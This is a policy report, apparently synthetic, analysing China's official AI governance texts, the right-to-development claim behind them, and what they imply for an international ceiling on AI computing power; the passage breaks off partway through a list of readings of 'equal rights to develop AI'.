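# China's official positions on the right to develop AI, and what they imply for a ceiling on computing power

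## Who speaks for China on AI, and what is a compute ceiling?

China's official positions on AI governance are the speeches, plans and treaties in which its government has set out, since 2023, how countries should develop artificial intelligence and who should write the rules. The government repeatedly makes three demands: an equal right for all countries to develop AI, an end to what Beijing calls technological hegemony (a country using its technological lead to hold others back), and help for developing countries to build their own capacity. The two main texts are the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), which President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023, and the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan (the 2025 Action Plan), which the government published in Shanghai on 26 July 2025.

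Researchers and campaigners, mostly in the West, have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computing power anyone may use for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, had such a limit as its main provision. No government has signed such an agreement, and one would do little without China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for a global slowdown in September 2026 and wrote that it "will require cooperation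 with China".

### Why proposals target compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It can be measured by counting chips, usually in "H100-equivalents", after an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, or by counting arithmetic operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication, and a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) can be measured by the total number it takes. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that rate, a fair assumption for a large cluster, a thousand H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks.

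Building an AI model also takes data and algorithms, but these are files and ideas, and anyone who has them can copy them. Chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list four properties that follow from this:

- Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it.
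- A supplier or a government can keep chips from a particular user, which is much harder to do with an algorithm or a finished model.
- Inspectors can measure and verify quantities of compute.
- A handful of companies dominate several steps in the making of AI chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, describes how few companies the AI chip supply chain depends on. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. The parties to an agreement could therefore track each new chip from the factory to the data centre and, in the worst case, halt production.

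Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and assigned another 1.12 million to China. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Satellites can reliably pick out a site with about 10,000 H100s, because it draws some 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, but a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that doesn't stand out from above. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the 10,000-chip figure comes from one open-source analysis, and that a state might be able to hide a site even ten times that size.

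Limits on AI usually target compute, but they can target other things. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option that would restrict which models companies may use to automate their own AI research, for instance by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Nearly everyone who wants to limit compute also worries about algorithms, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, therefore combines a limit on training runs with restrictions on research that would make the limit less effective.

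### Two meanings of "at current levels"

A compute ceiling is an internationally agreed upper limit on computing power for AI. A ceiling "at current levels" could mean two quite different things.

A common ceiling sets the same limit for every country. It usually applies to the size of a single training run, in which case "current levels" means the largest run anyone has done so far. A national freeze limits each country to the total computing power it owns on the day the agreement starts, so "current levels" means a different amount for each country.

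In a hypothetical case, one country has eight million AI chips and another has one million. Under a common ceiling on training runs, both may train models up to the same size and keep buying chips. The first country can still run more experiments and serve more users, but the second could close that gap if it has the money and can find a seller. Under a national freeze, the ratio stays at eight to one for as long as the agreement lasts. This matters a lot for China, which will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, according to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026).

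The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, is the most detailed example of a common ceiling. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside a monitored site. At the half-speed rate above, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the banned size, which helps explain why the limit is so low. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and each could independently check the other's compliance.

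That ceiling is far below current levels. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit, and the largest training runs of that year took about 5 × 10²⁶. The draft would allow existing models to stay in use but forbid anyone from training comparable models from scratch. Scher and colleagues argue for a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because a given amount of compute yields a more capable model each year.

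Other proposals come closer to a common ceiling at current levels. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a numerical threshold. One would ban runs from 10²⁴ operations, another from 10²⁵ and two from 10²⁷. The 10²⁷ threshold comes closest, at about twice the largest runs of 2025. It would also be easier to enforce than the lower ones. Reaching 10²⁷ operations within a year takes over 60,000 H100s, well above the minimum size that satellites can spot, whereas the hundred chips in the container could reach 10²⁴ in about eight months.

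National freezes are rarer in the literature. Two of the eight proposals include caps on chip production, which would slow the growth of the world's total computing power without fixing any country's share. The closest example of a national freeze is a blog post, Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, which suggests that the United States and China negotiate limits on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. Other countries could build more because they are far behind. If the American and Chinese limits were set at zero, this would be a national freeze for those two countries only.

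A freeze also needs a unit of measurement, and the choice affects how much compute a country could still add. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a country limited to a fixed number of gigawatts could keep adding compute by replacing old chips. A limit on the number of chips would also allow this unless the agreement converted them into H100-equivalents. Negotiators would also have to decide whether chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Chinese or Malaysian.

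### Whose words count as China's

News reports that begin "China says" may be based on anything from a speech by Xi to a newspaper editorial. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei also called for the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, dismissed the essay in an editorial the next day, but it was not speaking for the government. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, gave the government's response on 14 September, when he was asked about the essay at a regular press conference. He said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance.

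Specialists judge the authority of an official comment by the rank of the office that issues it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) takes this rule from Alice L. Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics. Applied to AI, the rule gives roughly this order.

1. Xi's speeches, and treaties that China signs. Xi leads the Communist Party as well as the state, so other officials work from what he says. The speeches tend to be broad. Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting*, asked the region to "encourage the broad application of AI" and gave the subject only a few lines. A treaty is narrower but creates legal obligations. The main one on AI is the agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. Foreign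 Minister Wang Yi signed it for China, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

2. Documents of the State Council, China's cabinet, such as plans, white papers and regulations. They commit the whole government rather than one department, and they contain more detail than speeches do. The 2025 Action Plan belongs at about this level.

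3. Statements by ministries and regulators. The foreign ministry often fills in what a speech leaves out. On the day Xi announced the 2023 Initiative, a spokesperson listed its core components in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The commerce ministry matters because it handles export controls and trade talks with Washington.

4. State media. An editorial in People's Daily represents the Party's Central Committee and stands well above the rest, though it still doesn't bind the government to anything. Global Times is a commercial paper under People's Daily, and Miller's view is that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense.

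5. Scholars, including those at state universities and institutes. They speak for themselves.

A statement's rank depends on who made it, not on which outlet published it. On 24 September 2026, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported an announcement by He Yadong, a commerce ministry spokesperson, that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks. The announcement ranks third in the list, as a ministry statement, even though it appeared in the same paper as the editorial against Amodei. Likewise, a speech that the state news agency Xinhua prints in full still ranks as a speech.

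Sources differ on how much to read into Global Times. Miller's verdict would suggest ignoring it. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* describes the newspaper as a channel that the propaganda system has used for deliberately vague signals, and Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist interviewed by The China Project, reads early commentary of this sort as a sign of domestic pressure that the government chooses to allow. These views are more compatible than they seem, because a signal can be useful to the government precisely because it can be disowned, and still be weak evidence of what the government would sign.

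High-level statements can also contain little detail. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a further dialogue in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported this in a few sentences, and Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, called the foreign ministry's one-page statement "light on details". The agreement is official, but the announcement does not define what counts as an incident.

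In this report, "Beijing accepts" and "Beijing rejects" are based on the first three levels. If those levels conflict, the report follows the higher one. If they differ only in detail, it uses the ministry's version to explain the speech. It cites state media, always by outlet name, as evidence of mood and of what Chinese readers are told. Chinese scholars are often the only people who explain the reasoning behind a position or discuss a compute ceiling at all, but the report does not treat their arguments as policy.

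### Milestones, October 2023 to November 2026

- 18 October 2023: Xi announces the 2023 Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing.
- 1 July 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building.
- 16 November 2024: Xi and US President Joe Biden affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 26 July 2025: China publishes the 2025 Action Plan in Shanghai.
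- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement that founds WAICO.
- 14 September 2026: The foreign ministry answers Amodei's call for a slowdown and for curbs on China.
- 26 September 2026: China and the United States announce an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Xi calls for the broad application of AI at the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

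## What do the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan say?

Both texts are only a few pages long. The 2023 Initiative has a short preamble and 11 proposals, and the 2025 Action Plan has a preamble and 13 numbered points. They are policy statements, so they create no legal obligations. The government published both in Chinese and in official English. The two versions differ in places, where the English is usually milder.

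### The 2023 Initiative

Five days after Xi announced the Initiative, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

The Initiative's fourth proposal matters most for a compute ceiling. The English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that every country, regardless of its size or system of government, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". The Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, has no "should" in this clause and says that all countries have the right (都有…权利). The Initiative doesn't give a legal source for the right, though Beijing connects it to a 1986 UN declaration on development.

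The 2023 Initiative doesn't define "equal". The word could mean that the same rules apply to all countries, or that all countries end up with similar capacity. The last proposal supports both readings, since it combines "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" with aid to developing countries to narrow the gap in capacity.

Two sentences of opposition follow the equal-rights clause:

- Beijing opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. In Chinese the verb is stronger: to obstruct maliciously (恶意阻挠).
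- It also opposes the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers and disrupt the global AI supply chain. The Chinese has "development barriers" (发展壁垒), and the supply chain is maliciously cut off (恶意阻断) rather than disrupted.

"Unilateral coercive measures" is the UN's term for sanctions and similar pressure that states apply without Security Council authorization. American export controls on chips are the obvious target, though the Initiative names neither the controls nor the United States. The term would not cover a limit on computing power that China had negotiated and signed, because that limit would not be unilateral.

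The English version omits "maliciously" (恶意), which makes it more polite but also broader, because it covers any group that obstructs another country's AI development, whatever its motive. The Chinese version leaves more room, at least on paper, for a restriction that countries adopt in good faith. This difference is weak evidence of China's position, though, since 恶意 may be there only for emphasis.

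The Initiative's fifth proposal, on safety, calls for a system to test and assess AI by level of risk, with "tiered and category-based management", meaning stricter rules for riskier systems. The companies and laboratories that develop AI should make it easier to explain and predict, and should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Initiative has no test for whether they have met this duty and no consequence if they fail. The only comparable request to governments concerns military AI, on which all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible.

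Beijing supports discussions within the UN framework about setting up an international body to govern AI, but this stops short of proposing a body with particular powers. Another proposal calls for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach, and full respect for differences between countries' policies. A body working on those terms could adopt a compute ceiling only if every member agreed.

The Initiative does not mention computing power at all.

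### The 13 points of the 2025 Action Plan

The Plan came out at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that Premier Li Qiang opened. The official English is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), and Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) carries the Chinese. By theme, the points are:

- **Wider use (1, 3 and 9).** Countries should spread AI through industry, health care, education, farming and other fields. Public bodies should go first and regularly assess the safety of the systems they use.
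- **Innovation and what it needs (2, 4, 5, 6 and 7).** These cover research cooperation, computing infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy. Point 5 is a call for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves each government free to decide what is sensitive.
- **Standards and safety (8 and 10).** International standards bodies should work faster, and countries should build systems for assessing and responding to risk.
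- **International cooperation (11, 12 and 13).** The UN should be the main channel, leading countries should help developing ones, and companies and think tanks should talk across borders.

Point 4 bears most directly on a compute ceiling. Beijing wants the world to speed up construction of clean power, networks, data centres and "intelligent computing power" (智能算力, computing capacity for AI). It also wants countries, especially in the Global South, to get the support they need to develop AI in ways that suit their own conditions. A common ceiling on the size of training runs would allow this construction, while a national freeze would forbid much of it.

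The same point includes a "unified computing power standard system". The American National Standards Institute's summary, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), lists this among the main standards-related elements. The Plan doesn't define what the standards would measure. They are part of a programme to build more computing power and make systems work together, though an agreed unit of compute would also be useful to anyone who wanted to limit compute.

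Point 7, on energy, covers standards for energy and water efficiency, low-power chips and efficient algorithms. Efficiency standards restrict how much electricity a given amount of computing may use, but they do not limit the total amount of computing. More efficient algorithms would make a ceiling on computing power less effective.

Beijing has continued in this direction. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, issued a follow-up plan with other departments. The plan's eight areas include better access to computing power, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

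Point 2 similarly encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" (降低和消除技术壁垒). Like the 2023 Initiative, it refers to barriers, but it does not attribute them to anyone.

Most of the safety content is in Point 10, which covers risk assessment, targeted prevention, tiered management, testing, research on making AI easier to interpret, and ways to trace AI services in case of misuse. The Chinese text is slightly more concrete than the English, with mechanisms for sharing threat information (威胁信息共享) and handling emergencies. The Action Plan no longer includes the phrase about human control, although its preamble still has "controllability" as a goal. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, Li argued in his opening speech that humans should always control AI, so the omission is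 weak evidence of a change of view.

Point 11 of the Action Plan made the idea of a UN institution more specific and more modest. Under it, countries should support an international scientific panel and a global dialogue, both under the UN, instead of discussing a body to govern AI. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) records that the panel has 40 experts and that the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments talk, so neither could impose a ceiling on computing power. China proposed WAICO separately, on the day it published the Plan.

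Point 11 also introduces respect for "developmental differences" (发展差异). The English is vague, but the UN's Spanish version, attached to *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025), has "diferencias en el grado de desarrollo", or differences in the degree of development. Read that way, the phrase could support looser obligations for countries that are behind in development.

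In point 12 of the 2025 Action Plan, Beijing encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries through infrastructure projects, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. The list also includes a platform for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a China Daily commentary by a Fudan University researcher, takes the prominence of capacity-building as a sign that the Plan upholds the right to development. That seems fair, but the emphasis has changed. The 2023 Initiative presented the right alongside objections to countries that obstruct others, while in the 2025 Plan it appears mainly as a request for help.

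The official English version of the Plan is firmer than the Chinese in some places. Translators added "we need to" at the start of many sentences where the Chinese has only a verb. The English also says AI "is" an international public good, while the Chinese says it "can also be" one (也可以是). The newsletter Sinocism translates this phrase as "can also serve as".

### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
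|---|---|---|
| Launch | Xi, at the Belt and Road Forum | World AI Conference, with Li Qiang attending |
| Equal right to develop AI | Stated for all countries | Absent |
| Exclusive groups, monopolies, coercive measures | Opposed | Absent |
| Barriers | Opposition to creating them | Countries should "reduce and remove" them |
| Differences between countries | In policies and practices | In development |
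| Computing power | No mention | Faster construction and unified standards |
| Safety testing | By level of risk | By level of risk, plus threat-sharing and emergency response |
| Human control | A duty of developers | Only "controllability" as a general goal |
| Military AI | Prudence, especially from major countries | No mention |
| UN role | Discussion of a body to govern AI | Scientific panel and global dialogue |
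| Compute limit, training threshold or pause | None | None |

The word "oppose" (反对) occurs four times in the Initiative and never in the Plan. The Plan mentions rights only for owners of patents and software copyrights and for women and children, not for countries.

### Why the Plan is milder

Chinese officials were no milder that day, and their speeches included things that the Plan leaves out. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reported Li's warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. According to the news report *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*, he also said that all countries and companies should have equal rights to use AI, and listed a shortage of AI chips among the bottlenecks. He named no country, as Bloomberg's *China Premier Warns of AI ‘Monopoly’ as US Effort Quickens* (2025) noted.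 That afternoon the deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, complained of "unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

China may have wanted foreign governments to endorse the Plan. *外交部:推动人工智能朝着有益、安全、公平方向健康有序发展* (Huang, 2025) reports that China had invited senior representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations, and a guest with close ties to Washington would not want to endorse an attack on "exclusive groups". Ma thanked "all countries" for contributing to the Plan's adoption. *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang, 2025), a Xinhua column by a Tsinghua University professor, calls the Plan a joint release by China and its international partners.

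However, it is hard to identify any partners. The Plan has no list of signatories, and Fu, China's ambassador, sent it to the UN in China's name alone. Guo Jiakun called it "China's wisdom and contribution" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Almost a year later, Basu wrote in *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push on AI. Most of the guests would also have had little reason to object to an equal right to develop AI, so a search for co-signers is a weaker explanation for dropping that clause than for dropping the language of opposition.

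The timing suggests a different motive, which is to look cooperative in comparison with the United States. On 23 July, three days before the Plan appeared, the White House published its own AI action plan, which included stronger enforcement of export controls on AI compute. Liang's column draws this contrast, and Graham Brookie, one of the experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, considers the closeness of the two dates "no coincidence". However, China holds the conference every July, and officials are unlikely to have written 13 points in two languages in three days. They could still have expected the American plan and adjusted the tone in advance.

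The same conference's declaration from a year earlier, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), is a reason not to give Washington's plan too much weight. It had already dropped the objections to exclusive groups and coercive measures, and opposed only "discriminatory and exclusive data training". But it kept equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules, and added a right of all countries to "independent development". The harsh language therefore disappeared in 2024, under a different American president, and only the loss of the equal-rights clause was new in 2025.

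The type of document probably explains these omissions better than the guests or the date. In September 2024, ten months before the American plan, China issued its own action plan on AI capacity-building. That plan also has no clause on equal rights to develop AI and no statement of opposition. Ma described the 2025 text as an attempt to turn consensus into "concrete actions", and a complaint about others' conduct fits awkwardly into a list of things for everyone to do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the drafters put general principles such as fairness and respect for sovereignty in the preamble and could have added equal rights there. They chose not to, perhaps partly to look cooperative compared with Washington.

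Beijing did not withdraw the older language. China (2025), a November submission to a UN commission on science and technology, consists of the full texts of the Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration, the capacity-building plan and the Action Plan. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reported that at the 2026 conference Xi criticised American curbs on sharing technology. The Initiative also has more authority than the Action Plan, because Xi announced it. The Plan appeared under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, and Concordia AI pointed out in 2025 that no government body had publicly taken charge of carrying it out.

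### Could the safety clauses carry a compute ceiling?

Tiered management offers the best basis for a ceiling on computing power. A regulator has to sort AI systems into tiers by some measure, and the size of the training run is an obvious candidate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves small runs unrestricted, requires approval for medium ones and bans the largest. A ban could therefore be the top tier of a system that Beijing already supports in outline.

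The Initiative's duty to keep AI under human control also supports a ceiling on computing power. If developers could not reliably control models above a certain size, training one would breach that duty. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that humans might be unable to predict or control AI in charge of its own training.

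Other wording gives a little support to a ceiling on computing power. A common ceiling would fit the Initiative's "equal rules", and an analysis at Just Security finds that the Plan's overall tone is not deregulatory. Looking back on the Plan's first year, Yao and colleagues at Fudan University call for "clear red lines on security issues", but they are scholars and don't propose a compute limit.

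The verbs in the safety clauses, however, are assess, test, share, trace and explore, none of which means forbid. A regulator can use tiers to decide how closely to watch a system without making any system illegal, and neither text shows that Beijing intends a top tier of banned training runs. Chinese commentary on the Plan also leans away from prohibition. *中国发布人工智能全球治理行动计划,传递出哪些信号?* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) quotes Liang telling the Chinese-language Global Times that governance here "is not regulation" but promoting development and ensuring safety (不是监管,而是促进发展、保障安全). Liu praises tiered management because it replaces "one-size-fits-all regulations", a label that could easily be applied to a single worldwide ceiling.

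China has not accepted the principle of a ceiling, and a negotiator could not cite point 10 as proof that it has, because the drafters left that principle out. China could probably still sign a common ceiling without contradicting itself. It could present the limit as the strictest level of risk management, equal for all and adopted by consensus, and go on building the data centres in point 4. A national freeze is much harder to reconcile with either text, because it would stop much of that construction and give countries unequal allowances.

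## Where does the claim of a right to develop AI come from?

No treaty gives countries a right to develop AI. Beijing has based its claim to one on two older claims. The first is a right to development, which comes from human rights law and belongs primarily to people. The second is a right to use technology for peaceful purposes, which comes from arms control and belongs to states.

### The 1986 Declaration

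*Declaration on the Right to Development*, Subedi's legal commentary on the UN's website, traces the right to development to Kéba M'baye, a Senegalese jurist who proposed it in 1972. Developing countries were then campaigning for a New International Economic Order, meaning rules of trade and finance that would suit them better. From the start, the right therefore meant that governments owed their people a share in development and that other countries owed developing countries favourable conditions for it.

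The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* included both sides. The Assembly adopted it on 4 December 1986 by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against it, and Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained.

The Declaration isn't legally binding. Later UN texts repeat the right, including the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, but most of those aren't binding either. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights is a treaty that includes the right, but it binds only African states. A UN working group has been drafting a worldwide treaty, and the Human Rights Council published a first text in January 2020.

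Under Article 1, the right belongs to "every human person and all peoples", who may take part in, contribute to and enjoy development. States mainly have duties to create the conditions for development at home and to cooperate with each other abroad. But the right isn't only individual, since peoples hold it too, and Article 2 also gives states a right to make their own development policies. Subedi accepts that the Declaration can be read as also giving states a right to development that they can claim against other states.

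Article 6 of the Declaration treats all human rights as indivisible and calls for the same attention to civil and political rights as to economic ones. Article 7 links development to disarmament "under effective international control", so the drafters didn't see every international limit on technology as a threat to development.

### China's version of the right

China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *The Right to Development* (2016), for the Declaration's 30th anniversary. The paper quotes the Declaration with approval but departs from it in two ways.

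Unlike the 1986 text, the white paper ranks rights. It calls subsistence and development "the primary, basic human rights" and treats protecting the right to development as the precondition for the others, including civil and political rights.

The paper also broadens who holds the right. Besides individuals, it names "the country, the nation and the entire population" as holders. In practice, the state exercises much of it through five-year plans, poverty programmes and human rights action plans, which take up a large part of the paper.

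In the white paper, the State Council Information Office called for all countries to have "equality of rights, opportunities and rules" in economic cooperation. Seven years later, the 2023 Initiative used the same three nouns in the same order, but applied them to AI. The Initiative cites no legal source, so this repetition is some of the best evidence that it draws on the right to development.

### The dispute over who holds it

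Doubts about the right are older than the Declaration. In 1985 the American political scientist Jack Donnelly published an article about the right called "In Search of the Unicorn". The main objection to China's version is that a human right is normally a claim that a person has against a government. If the country holds the right and the government speaks for the country, the government is on both sides of the claim.

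If a government clears a village to build a dam, the Declaration entitles the villagers to a meaningful part in the decision and a fair share of the benefits. But a government that regards itself as the holder of the right can answer that the villagers are obstructing the nation's development.

Critics also argue that the ranking can excuse abuses. If development comes first, free speech and fair trials can wait, possibly for a very long time, because according to the white paper "there is no end either to development or to realizing the right". The 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna reaffirmed the right to development, but its final declaration says that a lack of development can't justify curtailing other rights.

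Beijing replies that poverty is the biggest obstacle to human rights, and that people who lack food and schooling can't make much use of their other rights. The State Council Information Office points out that China has lifted 700 million people out of poverty, over 70 per cent of the worldwide reduction, and that average life expectancy rose from 35 years in 1949 to 76 in 2015. It also denies that individuals and the country are rivals, arguing that each can develop only with the other and citing the Declaration's preamble, which treats equal opportunity as a prerogative of nations as well as of individuals. In the white paper's conclusion, reprinted in China Daily's *China issues white paper on right to development* (2016), the Office concedes that there is always "room for improvement in human rights".

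The reply is strong on poverty, but it doesn't show that China had to restrict other rights in order to grow, and it leaves the villagers with no one independent to appeal to. Beijing's case is stronger against other states than against its own citizens. The Declaration doesn't support ranking some rights above others, but it gives some support to the demand that other states not obstruct a country's development. The claim about AI is also a claim between states. The 2023 Initiative says that countries have equal rights to develop AI and doesn't mention individuals as holders of that right.

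### From development to AI

China extended its position on development to AI through the Global Development Initiative, which Xi proposed at the UN in September 2021 to put development at the centre of international cooperation. In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang told the Security Council that China was ready to carry out the initiative "in the field of AI", together with Xi's initiatives on security and civilisation (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*).

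That speech already contained most of the later position. Zhang called equal access to AI crucial for closing the gap between North and South, and accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing others in pursuit of technological hegemony. But he spoke of access to AI and sharing its benefits, not of a right to develop it. The 2023 Initiative, released three months later, stated that countries have equal rights to develop AI.

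### The parallel claim to peaceful uses

Arms control treaties gave Beijing a second argument, which avoids the problem of who holds the right because in these treaties it belongs to states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combines limits on weapons with a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons also protect peaceful uses.

In 2021 China proposed a General Assembly resolution about peaceful technology more broadly. It was China's first arms-control proposal at the UN in 30 years, according to the China Daily report *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021). *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists co-sponsors including Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Cuba and 22 others.

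The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) recognises "the inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. It also notes with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist.

However, the exchange must be consistent with states' international obligations, and the Assembly did not define "undue". It also said that fears about the spread of weapons are best handled through "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory" agreements. That position allows negotiated limits, as long as they apply to everyone.

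The Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. More countries voted no or abstained than voted yes. Not every supporter shared China's complaint. In *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on L.55* (2021), Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs justified the country's yes vote by saying that the resolution was compatible with existing non-proliferation arrangements.

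Opponents thought that it wasn't. They set out their reasons in the UN Secretary-General's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), a collection of governments' replies:

- Australia argued that the resolution would weaken the groups through which exporting countries coordinate their controls, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If members could no longer share sensitive information in confidence, they might refuse more exports.
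- The United States denied that there was a problem to solve. Controls affected 1 per cent of world trade or less, and exporting governments refused only a single-digit percentage of licence applications.
- The European Union reported that its members had blocked 603 exports in 2019, worth 0.02 per cent of the total.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024). The ministry accepted that states may control exports for their security. But it argued that the 1 per cent consists of the most advanced equipment, which poorer countries need to catch up, and that most of the refused applications come from developing countries.

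The point about advanced equipment is a good one, because a small share of trade can matter a great deal. The American and European figures also predate the broad US controls on AI chips for China, which began in October 2022. But the ministry gave no numbers for its claim about refused applications, and nothing in the dispute shows which refusals were undue. Both sides have cited the Secretary-General's report as evidence. The ministry wrote that the report lists many examples of undue restrictions. The Czech delegate, speaking for the EU, found no evidence of such restrictions in the report, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. The report can't settle the matter, because it consists of governments' submissions.

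New Zealand also objected on legal grounds. In *United Nations General Assembly*, Nam explained the country's vote against a later version by rejecting the claim that unilateral coercive measures violate international law.

AI was part of this argument early on. In its April 2022 reply, China listed AI and semiconductors among the fields where "certain States" were blocking normal transfers of technology. The United States, in its own reply, described AI as a tool that governments could use to watch their own populations, and defended export controls as a way to keep it from such governments. This revived the old disagreement over who holds the right. The United States cited the rights of persons as a reason to withhold technology from some users, while China called human rights one of the "pretexts" for denying states what they were entitled to.

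For a while Beijing treated AI governance and peaceful uses as separate subjects. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), from the Chinese central government, lists full implementation of the resolution as a priority in an item about weapons, and AI appears eleven items later. The 2024 working paper then tied the resolution firmly to development. The ministry said all states need peaceful use "to realize their right to development". Here the state holds a right that the 1986 Declaration gave to persons and peoples.

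The Assembly had adopted the resolution four times by early December 2026. On 4 December, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed the latest adoption, beginning his remarks with the rapid development of AI and the widening gap between North and South. He said the resolution had passed with a high vote but gave no count.

None of this amounts to a legal right to AI. China's 2022 reply called peaceful use an inalienable right "conferred by international law". China can cite treaties to support that claim for nuclear, biological and chemical technology, but no such treaty covers AI chips. For chips, China can cite only a non-binding resolution, which a large minority of states voted against the first time.

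### What "equal rights to develop AI" could mean

Beijing's official texts support at least three readings of the phrase, and they ask different things of other countries.

- **The same rules for all.** No country gets a special permission or a special ban. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text of the 2023 Initiative supports this with "equal rules for all countries", and so does the demand in the 2021 resolution for non-discriminatory agreements.
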